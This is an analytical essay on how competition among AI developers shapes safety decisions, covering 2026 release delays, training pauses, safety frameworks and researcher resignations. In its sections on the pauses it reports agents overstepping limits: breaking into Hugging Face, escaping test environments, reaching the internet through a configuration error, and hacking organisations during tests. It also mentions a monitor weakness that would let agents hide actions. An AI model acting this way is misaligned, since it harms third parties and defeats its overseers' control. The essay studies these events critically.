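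Other passages in the draft point to a commercial reason for Anthropic to want careful rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving dangers that its own approach could not remove. A serious accident at any frontier developer could also bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them, including Anthropic. This gives Anthropic a reason to favour common rules, and it gives some support to the company's statement in the draft that the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

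The filing is better evidence that Anthropic sees a conflict between caution and competitive position than of the conflict's size. Nearly every statement about the conflict uses "could", and none of the reported passages include an estimate of how many customers Anthropic would lose if it delayed a release by a month.

### Whether a rival would release anyway

Kaplan's argument is about training, but companies also apply it to release. They say that holding back a model protects nobody if a rival would soon offer a similar one anyway. Whether this is true of a particular launch depends on how likely the rival is to release its model, how soon it would do so, how well it would guard against misuse, and whether the company's own launch would make it hurry.

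Another developer will very likely match a withheld model's general ability soon. The top position on Epoch AI's index changed about every seven weeks in recent years, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak, which cites Epoch. A specific dangerous ability may take longer to match. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. If he was right, criminals could not have immediately bought an equivalent tool from another company.

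The rival's safeguards matter because people who want to misuse AI can choose the least protected model. A careful company may win honest customers from a careless one, but not the people seeking to misuse AI, so its launch does little to reduce misuse once the careless company's model is available. If the careful company launches earlier, it adds whatever misuse gets past its own filters. Downloadable models are the hardest case because users can remove the safeguards.

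Finally, a launch can lead rivals to release their own systems sooner. Google had kept its chatbot from the public until ChatGPT appeared, then opened Bard within four months. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao makes a similar argument about an earlier period. She reports that Google's leaders took up a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Chinese investors began funding very large models only after ChatGPT had shown that people would use them. OpenAI's researchers had expected somebody else to build such models soon anyway. If Hao is right, they were wrong by years, and their own work helped prompt others to build them. Her argument applies less well to 2026, when several companies already have the money, the staff and nearly equal models.

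Releasing a model can also help rivals technically, because they can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. They cannot do this while the model stays inside the company.

An example with invented numbers shows what a delay is worth when replacement is certain but takes three months. Suppose a company has a new model that would help criminals break into computer networks. Software makers will finish fixing the flaws it exploits in one year. Until then, once any such model is available without filters, criminals will use it to cause $100 million of damage a month. A second model adds no damage, because the criminals need only one. A rival is certain to launch its own version, without filters, within three months. The company could launch immediately, with or without filters that stop 90% of misuse, or wait until the rival launches.

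| What happens | Damage over the year | Extra damage compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits, and the rival launches after three months | $900 million | None |
| The company launches now without filters | $1,200 million | $300 million |
| The company launches now with filters, and the rival keeps to its date | $930 million | $30 million |
| The company launches now with filters, and the rival hurries and launches after one month | $1,110 million | $210 million |

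In the second row, the rival is certain to release its system, so "they will do it anyway" is true, but the delay is still worth $300 million to potential victims.

Customers also lose out when a company waits. If the new model is worth $80 million a month more to them than their current one, three months of it are worth $240 million. Counting that benefit, launching without filters does $60 million more harm than good. Launching with filters does $210 million more good than harm if the rival does not react, but only $30 million if the rival hurries. When the rival hurries (the last row), most of the harm comes from its model, which reaches criminals two months early.

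The result also depends on what people do with the extra time. If software makers start their repairs only when a dangerous model becomes public, and then need a year, criminals have a year of use no matter when the first launch happens. Waiting three months then only postpones the damage, and customers lose $240 million for almost no benefit. But if the company shows its model to the software makers during those three months, they can finish a quarter of the work before any criminal has access. This is the reasoning behind giving cybersecurity specialists early access, as Google did with Gemini 4. It works only if the company is ahead of its rivals and uses the lead to help defenders.

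### Grace's case for slowing down

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the industry's belief that AI development can't be slowed. She argued that many people who feared advanced AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without seriously trying. Societies have slowed or abandoned many technologies that looked valuable, including human cloning, nuclear power in many countries, some genetically modified crops, and some kinds of medical research.

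In one of her examples, scientists in the 1970s agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had worked out safety guidelines. The suspension held without a law, even though each laboratory could have gained by continuing in secret.

Grace also objected to the idea that only a worldwide treaty would help. Researchers can choose different projects, companies can publish less about how to make models more capable, and people who believe the danger is real can try to persuade others. If an argument convinces one developer that a system could kill everyone, it might also convince that developer's rivals, who would die too. A person who assumes that rivals will never listen may therefore not try to persuade them, even though trying takes little effort.

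The companies reply that AI differs from these precedents. Few people stood to earn much from human cloning, whereas AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and hope to earn it back. The biologists of the 1970s mostly worked in universities and knew one another. Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

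These reasons are much stronger arguments against stopping than against slowing down, and by late 2026 the chief executives had moved some way towards Grace's position. In the same essay, Amodei says that the industry needs to slow down enough to steer safely. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin reassuring the public.

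The companies' remaining case rests mostly on a lack of information about their rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wrote in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Such a company may wait while its rivals cut corners, or hurry to beat rivals who would gladly have waited. Grace's precedents are encouraging about the second possibility, but a company cannot learn from them which of the two it faces.

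### Leading in order to influence

Anthropic has a further reason for staying at the frontier, which Amodei calls a race to the top. It is supposed to work in three ways. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, they have to match its responsible practices to attract good staff, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

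Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He does not name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

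Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company could therefore raise standards and still increase the danger. Suppose its example would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If its lead also made everyone move faster, leaving less time for safety research and raising the chance by a third, the total would be back at 20%. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei writes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but the record does not show what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

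A related argument is that useful safety research requires the most advanced models. Vox described this belief at Anthropic in 2023, when the company's researchers were training a version of Claude to deceive people so that they could test ways of removing the deception. The argument is plausible, because weak models may not have the faults that matter in strong ones. But it justifies only building such a model, not selling it. Anthropic had studied the first Claude for months before offering it to customers. A company needs revenue to pay for its next model, so it cannot keep everything to itself for long, but this does little to show whether it should launch a given model in May or in July.

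### Signs of a race to the top

If competition spreads good practices, rivals should copy them soon after a leader adopts them. The evidence is stronger when the practice is expensive and no government has asked for it. Safety frameworks are the best-known possible example. After Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, other leading developers issued their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

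But governments were also pressing companies to write these frameworks. Britain asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to produce frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind published its own. The other companies may have learned from Anthropic's example what a framework could look like, but wrote theirs because of government pressure.

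More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and within days Altman said OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". In November OpenAI also decided to publish a technical measure of its models' progress, despite the commercial sensitivity. These moves look more like competition to raise standards, although both companies also needed to regain public trust after embarrassing security incidents that summer.

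Altman says OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He hopes other developers will build on the practice. Writing a safety case takes time away from training, so if other developers did this without being legally required to, it would be stronger evidence that they are willing to delay training for safety than another published policy would be.

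Weakened pledges are evidence on the other side. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in 2024 and that its current policy included thresholds for the fourth level, though these were less detailed than it had originally promised. Anthropic later ended its pledge to pause. By then, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had argued that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

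Competitor clauses spread in the same way as frameworks. Anthropic had one by October 2024, Google DeepMind by February 2025 and OpenAI by April 2025. Their lawyers may have noticed the same problem independently, or the companies may have copied each other. If they did copy, imitation among leading developers can spread escape clauses as easily as precautions.

Companies sometimes weaken their promises for reasons other than competition. Anthropic says its early lists of required controls were too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, and it found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A company without rivals might have revised such rules too. But Anthropic explicitly attributed the most important change, the end of its unconditional commitment, to other developers' likely behaviour.

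The examples suggest that companies readily copy practices that take little time, such as publishing policies and giving evaluators access. They have been much slower to copy promises to delay, and the company that made the clearest promise withdrew it.

### Releasing in steps

OpenAI's oldest argument for early release, which does not mention rivals, is that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company wrote that releasing successively stronger systems would let it find faults while the stakes were low and give people, governments and other institutions time to adapt. It also wrote that planning everything in advance would not work because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

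Releasing models gradually has advantages. A laboratory cannot foresee everything that millions of users will try. Lawmakers who have used a chatbot probably understand it better than those who have only read about one. If developers improved their models in secret for five years before releasing them, society would have to cope with the whole change at once.

The argument for iterative deployment supports releasing in small steps, but not necessarily releasing early. A company can release small improvements and still test each one for two months longer. It also needs enough time between releases to learn from them. If a serious kind of misuse takes five months to come to light and the company launches a model every three months, the second model is already on sale before the company learns how the first was misused. Strong competition shortens the time between launches, so companies can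 end up learning little from one model before they release the next.

An article in The New Republic complains that the people who bear the risk may not have agreed to it, and describes Anthropic's customers as its test subjects. It quotes the company's warning that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if a dangerous ability emerged after launch. Unlike customers, who can stop using a product, people whose hospital or bank is attacked by somebody else's AI agent never had a way to opt out.

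OpenAI expected the balance to change, and wrote in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment, Altman said that older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and that the industry now had to pay more attention to safe development and testing. Developers learn little about this kind of danger from public release, because the danger arises before any customer has the model. Altman has also said that it would be "very bad" if developers and the rest of the world handled the next four years as they had the previous four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

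### Competition against concentrated power

The remaining argument is that competition itself offers protection. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI, in a statement of 30 November 2026, said it wanted "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", rather than a race with one winner. OpenAI's *Our principles* describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and one in which power is spread widely. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls the second future safer because more people can then help society withstand the dangers.

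Customers have already benefited from competition. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Morningstar figures reported by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Lower prices make capable models affordable for schools, small firms and poorer countries.

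Rivals also limit what a company can do to its users, because the company has to listen to users who can go elsewhere. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without informing users, then reversed its decision after researchers criticised it. He objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, though he does not accuse it of bad motives, and adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

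Of the four arguments, this one is the strongest objection to the view that holding a model back is the cautious choice. A company that keeps its best model for internal use may still use it to design a better one, while outsiders work with older tools and do not know what the company can do. Wider access reduces that advantage and lets independent researchers look for faults.

But wider access also increases the number of people who can do harm. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* acknowledges that a world where any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others would not have the right balance of power either. A staged release that starts with, for example, outside researchers and several competing security firms can address part of the worry about secrecy without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities at once.

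The argument also supports having several companies more clearly than it supports any company's launch date. Aircraft makers compete even though none may sell an aircraft until a regulator has certified it. OpenAI praises competition, but it also said in the November statement that shared safety standards are essential to keep companies that "exercise greater caution" from suffering a competitive disadvantage.

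Common standards could themselves concentrate power. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests, evaluators and compulsory waiting periods, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to slow its rivals, which the company denies. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed exempting companies and open-source projects whose models stay below a high capability threshold. That would protect most small developers, but not a company about to cross the threshold, whose arrival would do the most to weaken the leaders' dominance of the market.

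## Pauses and delays in 2026, and what they cost

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld finished models, interrupted training and postponed a major training run, although no rival had agreed to do the same. Companies often argue that no developer can hold back alone, because its rivals would overtake it. How far these decisions count against that argument depends on whether the two companies could safely have gone ahead and on what they lost by waiting.

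### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic had trained a model of its Mythos class by February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. In the meantime, only a few partners could use it, to test and strengthen their defences against hackers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Anthropic held the model back because it had not finished the safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for attacks, and it kept selling its other models while it waited. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" even with the June release.

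Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, accused Anthropic of calling for restraint while trying to reach superintelligence first. Amodei replied on X in October with a list of decisions that he said had put safety ahead of business. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list included turning away customers under Chinese control. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. He also said that the four-month delay had given many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities.

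The size of the lead is hard to check. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it was about level with OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's unreleased model was already nearly as good as Fable 5 in February, it was probably ahead of every model available at the time, which fits Amodei's account.

Anthropic's sales grew quickly despite the wait. Based on the figures in its prospectus, monthly revenue averaged about $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly seven times the 2025 average, and rose to $5.7 billion in the third quarter, after the release. If the new models had caused that whole $3 billion increase, a four-month delay would have cost about $12 billion. Much of the growth would surely have happened without the new models, so the true cost is probably much lower, but it may still be billions.

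Although Anthropic withheld Mythos, an unauthorised group got access to it on the day in April when the company announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Even so, Mythos is the best counterexample to the claim that no company can hold back alone, since Anthropic had a finished product, a market for it and no recent accident. It also had enough of a lead to delay release, which most developers do not have.

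### OpenAI's two interruptions

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own security. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work in a more limited form fairly quickly.

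On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be capable enough at hacking to cross the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful answers or actions. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety research was the first work moved to the newly secured computers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

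OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today.

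Some of the burden will outlast the pause. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its more capable models when they use tools in training and testing. The monitors need about 20% as much computing as the models themselves. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do more research with the same chips, so this overhead may matter more in the long run than the two lost weeks.

The second interruption began on 20 September after, by OpenAI's later account, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, they copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have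 additional safeguards" and expected further pauses, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

This pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and its staff's use of them. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had exploited. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wrote in November that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", again without giving an amount.

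On 28 September, while training was still suspended, OpenAI also halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI kept the original Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers waited at most about two months for a newer model, although GPT-6.1 may have been better than the one they got.

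### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision, and explained that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work has not gone well enough by January.

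Smaller-scale research continued, but Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, and delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to security and safety, and more than 100 others were to follow. These transfers may slow model development more than the delay does, because researchers who are reassigned don't improve models while they are away.

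Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's work inside Anthropic gives this some support. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, six weeks without progress would lose as much improvement as 8 to 18 weeks would have a year earlier. The actual loss should be smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to train a new one.

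Anthropic also adopted Amodei's 14-day limit on using each new model that "advances the frontier" for capability research. Amodei presented the rule as an experiment and a first step towards a legal speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, its capability researchers would lack the newest one about 15% of the time. They could still use its predecessor, so the rule should slow them by much less than 15%.

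### What outsiders could check

Nearly all the dates come from the companies, and outsiders could confirm only some of the events around them.

| Delay | Length | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Mythos | About four months | The public launch in June, but not when training ended |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for its main part | The break-in, which Hugging Face detected itself, but not the pause |
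| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A software flaw that OpenAI found during the pause, but not the dates |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | That the planned launch did not happen |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | An earlier mention in the prospectus, but not the original start date |

The software flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers released new versions and published a record of the flaw after OpenAI reported it, so at least one result of the security work is public. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes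 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had stopped training in response, and planned to restart when OpenAI did, would have waited an extra three weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, companies find it harder to slow down together when they notice each other's moves late.

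Anthropic's delay has somewhat better support. Its prospectus, published on 26 October, already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month", and a false statement there would expose the company to lawsuits. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, believes the company rescheduled something. METR cannot confirm the rest, because its review ended on 29 October, before the training run would have begun.

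The 14-day rule is harder to check because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. An embedded evaluator could inspect records of who used a new model and for what. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but Tech Trenches points out that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days. In September, Amodei had admitted that in Anthropic's long published reports on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

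### What rivals did meanwhile

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had also paused some training. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that the two companies, both preparing to sell shares, now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety.

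Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI's pause instead of exploiting it. In Gan's model of the AI race, the other developers also reduce their research when one slows down. But Anthropic may have been reacting to its own problems rather than to OpenAI's example. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations.

Google had a comparable incident in May, when Gemini hacked three companies during a test. The company admitted this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. It then launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was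 "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

These launches show that a pause at two leading developers did not halt the industry, and that customers who wanted something new could get it from Google. The launches are not evidence that Google profited from its rivals' caution. Such models take much longer than a few weeks to build, so Google must have begun them before OpenAI stopped training in September. Google also restricted early access to two of its new models, which a company in a reckless rush would be unlikely to do.

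Whether many customers switched is unknown, because Anthropic's published accounts end in September and no comparable monthly figures exist for OpenAI. Little of a pause's cost would show up in sales figures so soon anyway, since a company that stops training still sells its finished models. The loss comes later, when its next model is late or weaker than it would have been. For Anthropic's delayed run, that means some time in 2027.

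For now, the length of the delays gives a rough idea of what the companies risked. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half of the seven weeks that the median leader has stayed in first place on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's six-week delay was nearly as long as that period. Delays of this length could therefore make a company lose first place for a while, though Anthropic's revenue had grown quickly without it.

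### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added almost $200 billion to the company's value, not counting shares promised to staff. A one-day rise is not enough to conclude that investors reward caution.

On the same day, however, the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes. Funds that copy an index have to buy a company's shares when it joins. They usually buy near the close of trading, and other investors may buy earlier in the day to sell to them. Tech Trenches reports that the shares had risen by about 7% in the morning. Nobody can say how much of either figure was due to the essay.

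The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay, so investors who thought it would do serious damage could have paid less for the shares when Anthropic listed on 19 November. On 30 November they mainly learned the length of the delay and the details of Amodei's proposals for legislation, which might hold back Anthropic's rivals too. The rise in the share price makes it unlikely that investors considered a six-week delay a disaster, but it doesn't show that they would tolerate one of six months.

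### Restraint or necessity

Sceptics doubt the companies gave up much. Tech Trenches argues that a delay means little when nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share sale. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings have often come close to a launch or a financing, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this.

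The delay may have a more ordinary explanation. A commenter replying to StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one group of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway. A shortage of computing power could have the same effect. Pre-training a frontier model needs a huge number of chips at once, and a company might have to postpone a run if it is still waiting for new data centres or needs its chips to serve paying customers. Nobody has published evidence that this happened at Anthropic. Even without a shortage, a company can use its chips for other work during a delay, and any revenue from customers reduces the delay's cost.

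OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to pause after its agents broke into another business, since a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. It would probably have had to interrupt some work even if it had no concern for anyone else. The pauses therefore show that competition does not prevent a company from repairing an obvious fault, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused any damage.

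The companies reply that they have accepted real losses. Altman said in August that getting safety right is "more important than any company's momentum". Amodei points to the revenue and the lead that Anthropic gave up. A commenter replying to StanislavKrym added that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, along with moving researchers to safety work. Another commenter argued that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead despite its announcement, an employee would probably expose it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on employees being free to speak.

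Both companies also admit that their own promises are not enough. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", while OpenAI wants shared standards, Mint reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision.

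Mythos and the postponed training run are the hardest cases for the sceptics to explain away, because Anthropic was not responding to a recent accident in either. If its account is accurate, a leading developer can delay a release by four months, or a training run by six weeks, without an agreement and without visible damage to its business, so the claim that nobody can ever hold back alone is false.

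A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Anthropic had a lead of several months when it began the Mythos delay, and it kept training other models during it. No company in 2026 stopped all frontier training for half a year while level with rivals that kept going, and Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible. If Anthropic remains dissatisfied in January and extends its delay while Google and OpenAI keep training, it will become easier to measure what a developer loses by waiting.

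## What departing researchers have said

Companies choose what to publish about their own tests and delays, so former employees are among the few people who can contradict them. Since 2023, researchers have left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, and critics often cite these resignations as proof that competition makes developers careless. The warnings mix observation with opinion. A researcher who saw a manager shorten a test is a witness, but the belief that AI will soon escape human control is an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, that a scientist outside the company could also hold.

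### Google before and after Bing's chatbot

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern chatbots, worked at Google from 2013 until May 2023. He told The New York Times that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of AI, careful not to release anything that might do harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, threatening Google's search business, and Google hurried to release its own. Hinton thought this competition might be impossible to stop.

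Some readers took the article to mean that Hinton had resigned to criticise Google, which he denied on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, also reports his view that Google would be much more careful than Microsoft. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to A.I."

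Hinton's praise for Google makes his remark about competition more credible, since he had no apparent wish to harm the company. He described it as a careful company that sped up because of a rival. But he was a researcher rather than a product manager, and he did not name any test that Google had skipped. The internal presentation and the overruled review that reporters described in 2023 are better evidence of which precautions Google gave up.

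Hinton also admitted to applying the replacement argument to his own career. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". By calling it an excuse, he implied that it did not fully justify what he had done.

### Safety research and products at OpenAI

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) focuses on this remark.

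He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that the team he ran had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but the press later reported that the team never received it.

Leike blamed products rather than rivals, and a company with no competitors might also give chips to a product that earns money before its long-term researchers. His complaint was about research on future systems, so it does not show that OpenAI tested GPT-4o or any other model too little before release.

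Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do. In a joint statement the next day, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety standard for future releases, and that they would delay launches if necessary. They did not dispute Leike's account of the computing power.

Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left OpenAI's work on the safety of very advanced AI, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* quotes William Saunders, who had left earlier that year, as saying that AI companies were behaving in a way "really not in the public interest". Saunders had signed a public letter with current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms. Eight departures from one field of research are hard to explain as one person's grievance, though some of the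 eight never gave their reasons in public.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and two of the eight, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, also worked there by July 2026. People who move to a rival have a motive to think badly of their old employer. But their moves support one part of the race-to-the-top argument, the claim that safety researchers prefer to work for a company they consider careful.

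### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which worked on preventing misuse of Claude. His last day was 9 February 2026, and he published his farewell letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*.

Newspapers mostly quoted his warning that "the world is in peril". In the letter, he attributed this to "a whole series of interconnected crises" of which AI was only one. He came closest to complaining about Anthropic when he wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society.

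Sharma did not say whether the pressures came from rivals, customers, investors or somewhere else. He did not mention any model that Anthropic had released too early or any safeguard that it had weakened. He also praised the company's "willingness to make difficult decisions" and was proud of having deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

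Sharma, a senior safety researcher, wrote in a footnote that he had discussed the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him, so outsiders don't know what his concerns were.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for The New York Times. Her complaint was much more specific and concerned advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertisers could use this "archive of human candor" to manipulate them. OpenAI said it would label advertisements and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that these promises would last, because the company was building an "economic engine" that gave it strong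 reasons to break them, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Hitzig's essay is evidence about commercial incentives in general rather than competition in particular. A company without rivals could also sell advertising, and might find it easier because dissatisfied users would have nowhere else to go. In this case competition worked partly in the users' favour. Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plan in a Super Bowl advertisement, hoping to win customers who disliked the idea. Altman replied to Anthropic rather than to Hitzig. He called the advertisement deceptive and argued that advertising pays for free access, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

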